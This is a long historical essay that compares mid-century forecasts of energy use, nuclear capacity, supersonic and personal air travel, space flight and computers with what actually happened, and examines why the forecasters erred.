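The 1963 study from Resources for the Future was right about energy use in 1980 by luck. Hans Landsberg and his colleagues assumed steady growth and forecast 141 exajoules for 2000. Reaching that figure from the actual 46 exajoules of 1960 takes growth of about 2.8 per cent a year, which gives about 61 in 1970 and 81 in 1980. Actual use was 70 in 1970 and 80 in 1980. It grew by more than 4 per cent a year in the 1960s, faster than they expected, and then by less than 1.5 per cent a year in the 1970s, so the two errors had cancelled by 1980. The method would have looked sound to anyone checking it that year, but growth stayed low and the forecast for 2000 was 37 per cent too high. Looking back after two decades, Landsberg wrote that a forecaster is "a captive of the time of writing or calculating".

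Amory Lovins, a physicist who campaigned for energy efficiency, is the exception in Craig and colleagues' account. The scenario he published in 1976 came very close to actual energy use in 2000. Most forecasters started from the trend in consumption, whereas Lovins used engineering and economic calculations of how much energy people could save. He argued that a low-energy future was feasible, not that it would happen.

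He was less successful with the details. In his scenario energy use was already falling by 2000, but actual use grew by 1.7 per cent a year during the 1990s. The scenario also included no nuclear power in 2000 and drew about a quarter of the country's energy from renewable sources, which actually supplied 7 per cent. The shares that Craig and colleagues print do not add up to 100 per cent, so the exact figures are doubtful, but he clearly expected a very different mix of fuels. In a survey of nearly 200 energy experts, those who favoured growth and nuclear power gave his study an E for analytical quality, the lowest grade, while those who favoured conservation and renewables gave it an A minus.

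In 1974 the Ford Foundation's energy project, like Lovins, published a low figure for 2000, about 106 exajoules in its "zero energy growth" scenario. Lane left this scenario out when averaging the conservation-minded forecasts to find the most likely future, and so excluded one of the most accurate figures available. Even this scenario was too high for 1985, with about 98 exajoules, a quarter more than the country used that year.

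Allen, Cooper and colleagues (1976), in *U.S. Energy and Economic Growth, 1975-2010*, forecast that the United States would use 107 to 133 exajoules in 2000, and the low end was only 4 per cent too high. Errors cancelled out here too. The group expected at most 254 million Americans in 2000, when there were about 280 million, and expected oil to cost 2.4 times as much as in 1975 after inflation, when it cost about the same. Both mistakes should have made the forecast too low, but it came out about right because people saved more energy than expected, even though prices were lower than expected. The group also wrongly expected electricity to take about half of all primary energy.

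### The Atomic Energy Commission's rising forecasts

Expectations for electricity mattered most to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had to persuade utilities that they would need reactors. In 1962 it published a chart of electricity demand to the end of the century. Craig and colleagues say the chart was meant to sell nuclear plants. The AEC's staff extended the historical growth of demand and used their own judgement to give nuclear power a rising share.

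In 1962 the AEC forecast 40 gigawatts of nuclear capacity for 1980. This was slightly too low, since utilities had already installed 39.8 gigawatts by the end of 1976 and capacity in 1980 was a little over 50. The AEC raised its forecast for 1980 to 60–90 gigawatts in 1964, 80–110 in 1966, and 120–170 in May 1967. Resources, the magazine of Resources for the Future, observed at the time that the top of each range tended to become the bottom of the next. The AEC's "most likely" figure in 1967, about 150 gigawatts, was nearly three times the actual capacity. The forecast had become less accurate over those five years because most of the new information consisted of orders for plants that nobody had yet built.

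The Atomic Energy Commission's best-known miss was its forecast in *Nuclear power 1973-2000* (1972) that the United States would have 825 to 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. Gielecki and Hewlett, in *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, compared that range with the 99 gigawatts that existed in 1994. By 2000 there were 97 gigawatts, according to the government's *Energy INFOcard*, so the forecast was about 8.5 to 15.5 times the actual capacity. The shortfall in electricity was slightly smaller than the shortfall in capacity, because operators had learned to run their reactors for more of the time. The plants produced 66 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1990 and 88 per cent in 2000.

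A paper from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences gives a different figure, 1,200 gigawatts by 2000, and attributes it to the Energy Information Administration. That agency was created in 1977, after official expectations had fallen. The lowest official forecast for 2000 was 850 gigawatts in 1974 and 625 in 1975. Since 1,200 is close to the middle of the AEC's 1972 range, the paper is probably citing that forecast and naming the wrong agency.

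### What "too cheap to meter" meant

In a 1954 speech to science writers, Lewis Strauss, then the AEC's chairman, said he expected the next generation to have electricity "too cheap to meter" in their homes. He did not say where it would come from. Defenders of nuclear power have argued that he meant fusion, which joins light atomic nuclei, and not fission, which splits heavy ones and is the process in all commercial reactors. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, made this case in 1980, pointing out that Strauss championed the AEC's fusion programme but could not mention it openly because it was still secret.

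The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, by the agency's historian Thomas Wellock, makes the theory that Strauss meant fusion look unlikely. Wellock found no evidence for it in Strauss's papers. The staff's suggestions for the speech were about the reactor programme, and the speech focused on fission. A few days later, reporters on a radio programme asked Strauss about the remark and about commercial power from "atomic piles", an early name for fission reactors. He replied that he expected his children and grandchildren to have power too cheap to be metered, as water was then, and hoped to live to see it. When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he was far more cautious and called fusion power a very long-range prospect.

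Strauss had also told the science writers that he was making predictions as a private person. Utilities disliked the phrase "too cheap to meter." The president of one utility, Cleveland Electric Illuminating, called it a myth because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. Even if fuel were free, somebody would still have to pay for the power station and the wires. Strauss almost certainly meant fission, but his words are poor evidence of what the AEC or the industry expected. Utilities that bought reactors in the 1960s hoped only that nuclear power would be somewhat cheaper than coal.

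### From fixed prices to cancelled orders

In the early 1960s, industry and government generally agreed that nuclear power would not compete with coal until the 1970s. Then, in December 1963, General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price of $132 per kilowatt of capacity. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978) reports that coal plants then cost $110 to $160 per kilowatt, and their fuel bills were higher. Under this kind of "turnkey" contract, the manufacturer handled design, construction and licensing, and bore the risk of rising costs. General Electric and Westinghouse sold thirteen plants this way before withdrawing the offer in 1966. They charged about $1.25 billion for plants that cost them an estimated $2.3 billion, a figure that Montgomery and Quirk regard as an educated guess.

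The official figures misled forecasters because they left out these losses. Utilities reported what they had paid, so the turnkey plants finished in 1970 and 1971 appeared in the statistics at about $125 per kilowatt. By then utilities were bearing the construction costs of newer plants themselves. They had estimated $155 per kilowatt for the plants they ordered in 1968, but the ones finished by the start of 1977 cost about $460. Inflation explains only part of the increase. Even if utilities had paid for everything at 1976 prices, general construction inflation would have raised the original estimate to only about $280. Montgomery and Quirk attribute most of the early increases to bottlenecks and most of the later ones to changes in licensing, although the role of regulation is still disputed.

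There were public warnings about nuclear costs well before the full costs were known. In its annual report for 1966, General Electric admitted that its earlier commitments were affecting its earnings. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public utility, had ordered two reactors in 1966 after estimating that nuclear electricity would cost 2.40 mills (thousandths of a dollar) per kilowatt-hour, against 2.90 for coal. By June 1967 its estimate for nuclear power had risen by 15 per cent, and it called the choice between the two "about a standoff". A few weeks earlier, the AEC had again raised its forecast for 1980.

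Utilities still ordered 38 reactors in 1972 and 37 in 1973, partly because coal was also becoming more expensive and new air-quality rules made coal plants harder to build. The oil embargo made nuclear power's competitors more expensive, but higher energy prices and a recession also slowed the growth of electricity demand. Utilities were short of money, and nuclear plants needed the most money up front and took the longest to build. The trade magazine *Electrical World* estimated that the schedules of 36 per cent of the reactors under construction slipped in 1974, mostly because utilities chose to delay them.

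In 1975 and 1976 utilities ordered seven reactors and cancelled sixteen. Orders had therefore collapsed before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which people often blame for the collapse. Utilities placed their last order of the century in 1978, and Gielecki and Hewlett report that utilities completed none of the reactors ordered after 1973.

### How much was demand and how much was cost

A rough calculation separates the AEC's error about electricity demand from its error about nuclear power's share of the market. If Dupree and West had been right about total energy use and Starr about electricity's share of it, power stations would have used about 100 exajoules in 2000. They actually used about 34 using Craig and colleagues' figure for the share, or 40 using Joskow's figure of 39 per cent. Forecasters who followed these trends therefore overestimated power stations' energy use by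 a factor of between two and a half and three. If that had been the AEC's only mistake in 1972, the United States would have had between about 280 and 600 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000, but it had 97. The remaining error, a factor of roughly three to six, was in nuclear power's share of the market. In 2001 coal still generated half of the country's electricity and nuclear power about a fifth.

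Cost cannot explain all of that remaining error. A new kind of power station gains share mainly through new orders, and when demand slows, utilities order few plants, however cheap reactors are. But cost was hurting nuclear power even before the embargo and the slump in demand. In 1972, several utilities switched planned plants from nuclear power to coal, citing nuclear power's rising costs and delays.

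In 2026 the United States still has just under 100 gigawatts of nuclear capacity. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia entered service in 2023 and 2024, years late and at more than twice their estimated cost, but other plants have closed. Electricity use doubled about every ten years before 1973, but it is now only about a fifth higher than in 2000. It hardly grew between 2007 and 2020 and has risen since, partly because of data centres. Solar power, which forecasters underrated for decades, makes up the largest share of new generating capacity. Total primary energy use is about the same as in 2000, roughly half of what Dupree and West forecast for that year.

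## Transport forecasts compared with how people came to travel

Aviation forecasters of the 1960s were even further off than the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1967, speakers at a technical conference of the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, predicted a market for 1,250 supersonic airliners between 1972 and 1978. Only fourteen Concordes entered airline service, and the one other supersonic airliner, the Soviet Tu-144, was in service only briefly. According to FlightGlobal, the British Aircraft Corporation, which was developing Concorde with a French partner, estimated its own share of the market as "at least 250" aircraft, about eighteen times the number of Concordes that entered service.

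### Why airlines expected to fly faster than sound

Passengers had always moved to faster aircraft when airlines offered them. In 1959 Robert Six, the head of Continental Airlines, told stockholders that a supersonic airliner would cost about two and a half times as much as a subsonic jet but do more than three times the work. On those figures, the purchase cost per passenger would fall by at least a sixth, though this calculation leaves out fuel.

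Manufacturers reasoned similarly. *Trends in Commercial Air Transport*, by the Boeing engineers Goodmanson and Romberg, predicted that supersonic aircraft would probably handle most long-haul traffic. Boeing was so sure of this that it expected the 747 to end up as a freighter and made its deck wide enough for two cargo containers side by side. Joe Sutter, who directed the 747's engineering, had trouble finding people to work on it. But passengers filled the wide cabin, and the 747 became the best-selling large jet of the century.

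The American government joined the competition to build a supersonic airliner in June 1963, a day after Pan American announced options on six Concordes. President Kennedy told Congress that an American aircraft would cost no more than a billion dollars over six years, with at most $750 million from the government. According to Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast*, Boeing won the contract at the end of 1966 with a design that was meant to carry 300 passengers at 1,800 miles an hour and enter service by the mid-1970s. Its estimated weight rose from 500,000 to 675,000 pounds within a year, and in 1968 Boeing abandoned its distinctive swinging wings. By 1971 the government, the contractors and the airlines had spent a billion dollars without finishing a prototype. According to Airways' *Boeing's Supersonic Dreams*, Congress cut off the money that March, and in May the Senate voted 58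 to 37 against continuing.

Twenty-six airlines had reserved 122 of Boeing's aircraft, but these reservations were weaker evidence of demand than they seemed. The airlines had put down only $58.5 million in total, less than half a million dollars for each aircraft, when the estimated price had climbed to nearly $40 million. An airline might well pay a deposit of little more than 1 per cent just to avoid being left behind by its competitors. Nuclear forecasters misread reactor orders in the same way.

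Some people in the industry doubted supersonic airliners from the start. In 1961 William Hildred, director-general of the airlines' association, argued that their price and running costs would cripple the industry. Najeeb Halaby, who had promoted the American project as head of the Federal Aviation Agency, later decided that it would have been "a financial disaster for all concerned".

Forecasters were right that supersonic airliners could be built but greatly overestimated how widely airlines would use them. Concorde flew for 27 years, although the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, calls it an inevitable commercial failure. Around 1980 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, correctly expected subsonic aircraft to dominate long-distance travel for the rest of the century, but it still saw a possible market for 300 to 500 supersonic airliners.

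### A helicopter on the garage roof

In 1950 the science editor of the *New York Times* described an Ohio town in the year 2000 for *Popular Mechanics*. According to the University of Houston's summary, the town centre is an airport, triple-decker highways lead out of it, and the family helicopter's pad is on top of the garage. The editor predicted long-distance travel better than many aviation experts of the 1960s did. Supersonic rockets fly from the town, but they are so expensive that most people take ordinary jets.

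Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations included individual flying platforms and cheap transport that needed no roads. In 1970 the manufacturer McDonnell Douglas surveyed 304 senior people in air transport in a two-round Delphi study (Garvett and Taneja, 1974, *New Directions for Forecasting Air Travel Passenger Demand*). At least a quarter of them thought that by 2000 one in four people commuting more than 15 miles would fly to work.

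In 2000 the United States had about 220,000 aircraft outside the airlines and the armed forces, roughly one for every thousand road vehicles. The magazine Popular Science had printed many predictions of flying cars, but its *7 Flights Into the Future* (2003) conceded that "Air cars do not flit about our suburbs".

The helicopter already existed in 1950, so the forecast depended on somebody making one that was cheap and safe enough for people with little training. William Davis, a former head of the US Air Force's Office of Scientific Research, thought that any practical form of transport must be "suitable for an aged grandmother visiting her grandchildren", according to the introduction to a 1961 article by the rocket engineer G. Harry Stine, which is online as *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (2011). An airliner meets this standard because somebody else flies it, but a personal helicopter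 meets it only if the passenger can fly.

### Too late for the Moon landing, too early for the Moon base

Space travel fits the familiar account least well of the three cases, because forecasters were at first far too cautious. The introduction to Stine's article lists several predictions from just after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The table compares them with what happened. I. M. Levitt directed a planetarium in Philadelphia, and *Look*, a popular magazine, pooled the opinions of scientists.

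| Forecaster | Date of forecast | First person in space | First space station | First people to the Moon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levitt | Shortly after Sputnik | 1968 | 1980 | About 2000 |
| *Look* | Start of 1958 | 1970–1980 | None given | 1990s |
| Stine | About 1958 | 1967 | 1970 | None given |
| *Look* | January 1960 | End of 1961 | 1970 | 1967–1969 |
| What happened | | 1961 | 1971 | 1968 (orbit), 1969 (landing) |

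Within two years, *Look* moved its predicted date for reaching the Moon about 25 years earlier, and its new dates were almost exactly right. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Aerospace Forecast of Technical Requirements* (1960) also predicted that people would enter space during the 1960s. Both superpowers already had space programmes by then, so these forecasters, like RAND's space panel, were partly describing existing plans.

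Arthur C. Clarke wrote that he and other early advocates of space flight had "overestimated the time scale and underestimated the cost" (quoted in Arsov, 2025), and these two errors explain much of this record. In the 1930s, they had not imagined that anybody would spend billions of dollars on space flight. Governments did, so the first flights came earlier than they had expected, but the cost made it unlikely that ordinary passengers would follow.

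Forecasts of what would come after the first flights were much too hopeful. The timeline in Clarke's *Profiles of the Future*, as copied out by the forum user tinerj, puts planetary landings in 1980. If Clarke meant robots, this happened early, since Soviet and American probes had landed on Venus and Mars by 1976, but no person has yet landed on another planet. Kahn and Wiener listed permanent crewed installations in orbit and on the Moon as a single innovation. Crews have lived on the International Space Station continuously since November 2000, but nobody has built a Moon base, which Gordon and Helmer's panel had expected by 1984.

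Robert Heinlein went further than either in an essay written in 1949 and published in 1952. He imagined an elderly aunt with a bad heart who lives on the Moon and wants her family to visit, a trip that would have met Davis's test almost exactly. Heinlein also wrote that interplanetary travel was "waiting at your front door" and would be "yours when you pay for it". Readers still disagree about the second phrase. He was arguably right about the technology if he meant that a government could have interplanetary travel by paying for it, but wrong if he meant that families could buy tickets, as the visit to the aunt suggests. The twelve people who walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972 were all astronauts on government missions.

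### How to extend a speed curve

Some of these forecasters did not rely on intuition alone. They plotted the highest speed people had reached at each date and extended the line. Stine's article explains the method:

1. Mark the top speed of each kind of vehicle against the year. Stine's points include a person running at 10 miles an hour, a horse at 30, a train at 128 in 1905, and aircraft at 30 in 1903, about 500 in the late 1930s and twice the speed of sound in 1952.
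2. Notice that each vehicle follows an S-curve. Its speed rises sharply and then levels off near a practical limit, but a new kind of vehicle takes over and goes faster.
3. Draw one smooth curve along the top of all the separate ones. Robert Ayres, a physicist and economist, promoted this as the "envelope curve", and Garvett and Taneja reproduce one for transport.
4. Replot the curve with speed on a logarithmic scale, where growth by a constant percentage is a straight line.
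5. Extend the line and read off the year in which it reaches a given speed.

Forecasts of top speed can depend heavily on which data points are used. An aircraft flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, and the first person in orbit travelled at about 17,500 in 1961. Speed therefore grew 583-fold in 58 years, or 11.6 per cent a year, doubling about every six years. Light travels at 671 million miles an hour, about 38,000 times as fast as a spacecraft in orbit, and at the same growth rate people would reach that speed around 2057. If the data stop at Stine's figure for 1952, roughly 1,300 miles an hour, growth is only 8 per cent a year, and nobody would have reached orbital speed until the mid-1980s.

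The Air Force nevertheless got a much better answer. By Stine's account, members of its Office of Scientific Research drew a speed curve in 1953 to persuade people that space flight was coming and that the service should "get moving". They concluded that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957, and Sputnik did. Aircraft speeds alone would have pointed to a much later date, so they must have assumed that growth would get faster or included uncrewed rockets, which were already much faster. Stine told the story four years after Sputnik, and the near-perfect date may owe something to luck or to his telling. But the officers were right to take early space flight seriously when many scientists still thought it was decades away.

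That success seems to have led Stine to trust the method too much. He observed that the speed curve bent upwards even on logarithmic paper, so growth was faster than exponential. If speed doubles in ten years, then in five, then in two and a half, and so on, it will double an unlimited number of times within twenty years. He therefore predicted that vehicles carrying people would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982", and worried that the date might be too conservative. Heinlein had published a similar graph of human achievement in 1952, which Black Gate describes as rising ever more steeply.

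The crew of Apollo 10 reached nearly 24,800 miles an hour in 1969, and nobody has gone appreciably faster since. Even the cautious version of the curve, which rose 11.6 per cent a year, put the top speed at about 42,000 miles an hour that year and 1.3 million by 2000. The Technium's *Plateau of Progress* describes a later version by George Whitesides, then head of the space tourism company Virgin Galactic. He pointed out that if the old trend resumed, people would reach the speed of light by 2060.

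The science fiction writer and critic Damien Broderick, in *STINE* (1997), objected that the curve just joined the histories of several unrelated machines. Better steam engines do not lead to rockets, so the long trend could continue only as long as people kept inventing faster kinds of vehicle. Nobody has flown people on anything faster than a chemical rocket. The envelope curve in Garvett and Taneja's report goes beyond chemical rockets only by including a nuclear rocket, which nobody has ever flown. Stine knew he had no idea what the next vehicle would be, but he took the curve as evidence that somebody would soon invent it. When Broderick asked him about the article decades later, Stine stood by it and replied that science fiction was still too conservative (Broderick, 1996).

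The need for higher speeds also ran out. A spacecraft has to reach about 17,500 miles an hour to stay in a low orbit and about 25,000 to get to the Moon. Governments paid for those speeds to reach those places, but they had no comparable reason to pay for 100,000 miles an hour.

A forecast could still be far too high when its curve had an upper limit. Garvett and Taneja show a forecast of American aircraft speeds that uses a formula for population growth, speed = L ÷ (1 + ae^(−bx)), where L is the upper limit, x is the number of decades since 1920, and a and b set the starting point and the rate of growth. The forecast put L at 17,400 miles an hour, the speed of an orbit 100 miles up, with a at 140 and b at 0.652. These values give about 2,700 miles an hour in 1970 and 9,900 in 2000. The fastest jet in the world, the SR-71 spy plane of the 1960s, flew at a little over 2,000. The forecaster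 took the limit from physics, but aircraft stopped getting faster long before they came near it.

Ayres's defence of envelope curves was more modest than Stine's predictions. He argued that large systems have inertia, so a trend is more likely to continue than to break. In *Turning point* (2006) he repeated that argument for economic growth but said he no longer trusted it there, because several past drivers of growth seemed close to exhaustion.

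### The speed that passengers buy

A speed record needs only one vehicle and somebody willing to pay for it, whereas an airline has to fill seats every day. Forecasters nevertheless often assumed that airliner speeds would follow record speeds. In 1961 the Air Force analyst Ralph Lenz found that airliners had lagged military aircraft in speed by about six years in the 1920s and about eleven years in the 1950s. The lengthening lag was a warning that airliners were falling further behind. Fighters reached twice the speed of sound in the 1950s, so with an eleven-year lag airliners should have done so by about 1970. Concorde entered service in 1976 and has had no successor.

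The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at between 550 and 600 miles an hour. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft* correctly predicted that the 707's successors would cruise at up to 600. Today's Boeing 787 and Airbus A350 cruise at about 85 per cent of the speed of sound, or roughly 560 miles an hour at altitude, so the speed of ordinary air travel has hardly changed in almost seventy years. In the late 1990s, *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere*, a report by the United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC, predicted little change for another fifty years, for reasons of both physics and cost.

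The aviation industry was slow to give up on faster airliners. In the early 1970s the industry magazine Aerospace still anticipated airliners three times as fast as Concorde and, eventually, passenger rockets. In 2001 Boeing proposed the Sonic Cruiser, an airliner that would fly just below the speed of sound, and FlightGlobal said the time was right to revive fast jets. Boeing dropped the design the next year and developed the more economical 787 instead.

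Technical possibility was a poor guide to what people would build. Wang's collection of *Popular Mechanics* predictions includes one from 1950 by the chemist Irving Langmuir, who saw "no fundamental reason" why people could not cross the United States in a vacuum tube at 2,000 to 5,000 miles an hour. That may well be true, but no such passenger service exists.

### What the usual account leaves out

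Top speeds did not rise and families did not get helicopters, but flying became common. Airlines carried about 300 million passengers in 1970 and more than 1.6 billion in 2000. US airlines' revenue per passenger mile, a rough measure of fares, fell by about a third after inflation between 1978 and 2000, and more families could afford to fly abroad on holiday.

Some forecasters predicted this growth. In the McDonnell Douglas survey of 1970, the median expert expected air traffic outside the communist countries to reach a trillion passenger-miles a year by 1990 and two trillion some time after 2000. World traffic passed one trillion in the late 1980s and two trillion a few years after 2000. Both forecasts were good, even though the forecasters' industry stood to gain from exaggeration.

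The same experts were much less accurate about the aircraft. Half of them expected a nuclear-powered airliner by 1995, and half expected a thousand-seat airliner by 1990. No airline has flown either. Half also thought that cargo would bring in as much revenue as passengers by 1990, but cargo revenue is still a small fraction of passenger revenue. Their forecasts were more accurate when they extended steady growth in demand than when they expected something new to carry it.

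Satellites were another success. *Look* predicted that Echo, an experimental communications satellite, would launch in 1963, but it went up in August 1960, eight months after the forecast appeared. Satellites soon carried telephone calls and television across oceans, and later let drivers find their position. The Moon landing was also a success, since most of the experts consulted in 1958 would have put it at least twenty years later. Forecasters did overrate supersonic airliners, personal aircraft and passenger space travel, but they did not overrate mass air travel or the first decade of space flight.

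In late 2026 no airline flies faster than sound. The American company Boom flew a small test aircraft faster than sound in January 2025, but its planned airliner has not yet carried passengers. Electric air taxis, which take off vertically, are the nearest thing to the family helicopter. Chinese regulators certified a pilotless two-seater in 2023, but such aircraft are not yet in everyday use anywhere. SpaceX routinely lands and reuses the boosters of its Falcon 9 rocket, which has made launching satellites much cheaper, yet a seat to orbit still costs tens of millions of dollars and nobody has landed on the Moon since 1972. Driverless taxis have come furthest. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, sells rides without a driver in several American cities, and Chinese companies run similar services. General Motors' Autoline of 1965 needed a control cable under the road, but these cars steer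 themselves on ordinary streets with sensors and on-board computers.

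## Computing forecasts compared with what happened

Schnaars and Carvalho (2004), in *Predicting the market evolution of computers*, examined what people published about computers between the mid-1940s and 1964. They found that experts missed the computer's importance only before 1950, and that expectations soared afterwards. The belief that nobody foresaw the computer rests largely on a few remarks by experts who thought a handful of machines would be enough. By the 1960s, when many of the forecasts for 2000 appeared, experts generally accepted that computers would matter a great deal, but most misjudged how cheap computers would become, how many there would be and who would own them.

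### Why a handful seemed enough

In "An Unforeseen Revolution" (1986), the historian Paul Ceruzzi asked why even the people who built the first computers expected so few to be needed. He argued that they judged future machines by the ones they had. Those machines produced mathematical tables and solved scientific problems, seemed fragile and unreliable, and needed trained mathematicians to set them up. Demand therefore seemed limited to places that had both this kind of work and the mathematicians, and there were few of those in the late 1940s.

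Howard Aiken's career at Harvard fits this explanation. He conceived the Mark I mainly to calculate tables. IBM built the giant calculator, which began work in 1944. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Howard Hathaway Aiken*, his 1937 proposal sharply distinguished business from scientific calculation. IBM's punched-card machines already did companies' accounts, but scientists needed a machine that could handle negative numbers, use trigonometric functions and carry out a long calculation by itself. Harvard agreed to make no commercial use of the Mark I. A general-purpose computer can do both kinds of work by running different programs, but in 1956 Aiken still said that he would find it an amazing coincidence if one design suited both differential equations and department-store bills.

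The Mark I was slow, but it could run day and night, while the electronic computers of the time were often out of order. Aiken's Mark III, completed in 1950, seemed highly unreliable until its operators stopped shutting it down at weekends. Aiken also saw that too few mathematicians were available to write programs, and persuaded Harvard to start a degree course to train more.

Faster computers made it seem even more reasonable to expect that a country would need only a few. The Mark I took six seconds to multiply two numbers and the Mark III took 12 thousandths of a second, so for multiplication one Mark III could replace 500 Mark Is. But the amount of calculation grew, because once it was cheap, people used it for jobs that nobody would have paid a clerk with a desk calculator to do. Had the amount stayed fixed, each improvement in speed would have reduced the number of machines needed.

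The builders underestimated demand for computers, but they were too optimistic about how quickly they could build them. Wilkes (1967), in *Computers Then and Now*, recalled that the first ambitious machines took much longer to finish than people had expected.

Ceruzzi's essay appeared in *Imagining Tomorrow*, a collection that also covers technologies whose promise was overrated. The Christian Science Monitor's review, *The history of 'futurism,' and the future of space*, cited the book's chapters on X-rays, nuclear power and electric light as examples of a naive faith in painless revolution.

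### The famous sayings

Thomas Watson Sr, the head of IBM, probably never said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers. The IEEE Computer Society calls the remark "probably apocryphal", and in *Our Daily Bleg*, Shapiro, who edits the *Yale Book of Quotations*, found no record of it before a 1981 book of mistaken predictions. He cites an IBM source that traces it to a stockholders' meeting in April 1953, where Watson's son, Thomas Watson Jr, said that IBM had expected five orders from a sales trip for its 701 computer but won 18.

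History of Computer Communications' *The Entrance of IBM* has better evidence that Watson Sr underrated computers. It quotes his son's memoir, which says Watson Sr first expected computers to have no effect on IBM's business because he thought they and punched-card machines belonged in separate worlds. Others at IBM were more hopeful. Before the company built the 701, two of its staff thought they could find customers for thirty machines. That estimate was too high, since IBM made only nineteen, but the company soon had better models to sell. Customers had also kept their orders when IBM doubled the rent.

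Cohen (1998), in *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation*, found documents confirming that Aiken once said one or two computers would be enough. He was talking about a special kind of use, not everything the country might want to compute. The usual version of the remark, which *An Unclear View of the Future* dates to 1947, is misleading because it says six computers would meet the needs of the entire United States.

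Douglas Hartree, a British mathematical physicist, does seem to have made the mistake. When Lord Bowden, who joined the computer maker Ferranti in 1950, asked his opinion, Hartree said that the three machines then being built in Cambridge, Teddington and Manchester could do all the calculations Britain would ever need. Landau's *Three digital computers* (2008) quotes this from a lecture Bowden gave in 1969. Bowden added that Hartree told the story against himself for the rest of his life. The LEO Computers Society's *Douglas Hartree* gives a slightly different version, with a fourth machine for Scotland.

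Yet Hartree thought computers were important. Physics Today reports that in 1946 he said the implications of Alan Turing's planned computer were "so vast that we cannot conceive how they will affect our civilisation". He also contributed to LEO, the first business computer, which the catering company Lyons built. He could think computers important and still expect a country to need only a few if he saw them as national facilities, like large observatories.

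*Popular Mechanics* suggested in 1949 that future computers might have only 1,000 vacuum tubes and weigh 1.5 tons. The Centre for Computing History's *Computers in the future may weigh no more than 1.5 tons* gives the full sentence, which starts from ENIAC, an American army computer with 18,000 tubes and a weight of 30 tons. In its shortened form, the forecast was later mistaken for a gloomy one, though it predicted a twentyfold cut in weight. Even this was far too cautious, since by 1965 the smallest computer on sale weighed 59 pounds, according to a TIME retrospective (2015), or about a fiftieth of the forecast. The magazine had assumed that computers would still use vacuum tubes, which transistors replaced altogether.

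Some of the quotations are unreliable, but the opinion they express was common. *Business Week* wrote in 1963 that in 1950 most people had thought eight or ten "electronic brains" would satisfy everyone.

### The enthusiasm of the 1950s

Opinion changed quickly once companies began to buy computers. The IT History Society's *The future of computers ain't what it used to be* summarises Schnaars and Carvalho's three phases as a pessimistic 1940s, a wildly optimistic 1950s and a realistic period from 1958. According to *Chromium Plated Tabulator*, a history of early office computing, routine clerical work overtook scientific calculation as the main use of computers in the United States in the mid-1950s. Forecasters who counted offices instead of laboratories would have predicted demand for many more computers.

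Computer sales grew fast enough to justify most of the excitement. The United States had about a hundred computers in the early 1950s and 22,500 by 1965. Schnaars and Carvalho conclude that without this growth, the decade's forecasts would have looked absurd. Equally excited forecasts for other products failed, such as those for the Picturephone, a video telephone for which AT&T wildly overestimated demand, according to the IT History Society. So the enthusiasts of the 1950s may have succeeded partly because they picked the right product.

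Computing forecasts did overrate the benefits to the buyer. Yood found, according to Penn State, that by the late 1950s computers had clearly failed to deliver the rapid gains in office productivity that salesmen had promised. Most companies used them for simple tasks such as payroll, and senior executives were reluctant to hand their data to young computer managers. In a 1968 study reproduced in Ensmenger's *From Computer Operators to Operating Systems* (2009), the consultants McKinsey similarly reported that the technology was "outrunning expectations" but the economic payoff from new uses was losing momentum.

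Schnaars and Carvalho's evidence ends in 1964, so it cannot show whether experts expected computers to become cheap enough for ordinary people to buy. Forecasts made in the next few years are a better test.

### How many computers

In 1968 RCA, an electronics company that then made computers, predicted that the United States might have as many as 220,000 of them by 2000. The country had an estimated 45 million by 1989, about 200 times as many. Both figures come from Virginia Tech's *Prediction Problems*, a short list of mistaken forecasts. The list cites no RCA document and also repeats the Watson remark, so this second-hand forecast deserves some caution. *Prediction Problems* explains the error by saying that RCA assumed computers would stay large, expensive and difficult to operate.

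RCA could have done much better without foreseeing the personal computer. The United States had 22,500 computers in 1965 and, according to History of Information's *35,000 Computers Are Operational in the United States*, 35,000 in 1967. That was growth of about 25 per cent a year, whereas RCA's figure implied less than 6 per cent a year for the rest of the century. History of Information's *200,000 Computers are Operating in the U. S* estimates that there were about 200,000 by 1975. Nearly all of them were mainframes, the big central machines, or minicomputers, which were smaller but still far too expensive for a household. The total had nearly reached RCA's highest figure for 2000 a quarter of a century early, before personal computers had any real effect on it.

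Extending the 25 per cent annual growth from 1967 would have given a forecast of about 50 million computers in 2000. It would have been far closer than RCA's but still too low, because the country already had nearly that many in 1989. Dupree and West extended past growth in the same way for energy, and their forecast was almost twice the true figure.

The personal computer explains most of the later growth. If the number of computers had kept rising after 1975 as it had since 1967, the country would have had about 4 million in 1989, less than a tenth of the estimated number. These counts come from different sources, which may define a computer differently. RCA may have meant only complete systems of the kind it sold. But a good desktop machine of 1989 could do more than most mainframes of 1968, so it seems fair to count it.

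### Forecasts that began with the chip

Gordon Moore, head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, based the most successful computing forecast of the period on manufacturing costs. He published it in April 1965 in the magazine *Electronics*, under the title "Cramming more components onto integrated circuits". An integrated circuit, or chip, holds many electronic components on one piece of silicon. Moore explained that, at any given time, a certain number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. A maker who puts fewer on a chip spreads the packaging cost over too few components, and one who puts on more loses too many chips to defects. In 1965 the lowest-cost number was about 50, and it had been doubling roughly every year.

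Moore assumed that the number of components would keep doubling every year for ten years, a 1,024-fold increase. His graph put the 1965 figure at about 64, which gave 65,536 for 1975, and he rounded this to 65,000. He later reckoned that the industry had managed nine doublings instead of ten, which would mean about 33,000 components. *The Revolution Yet to Happen* (Bell and Gray, 1997) says that the number doubled every year until about 1972 and every year and a half after that, which also makes nine doublings by 1975. Moore's forecast was therefore too high by a factor of two, over a decade in which the number grew roughly five hundredfold.

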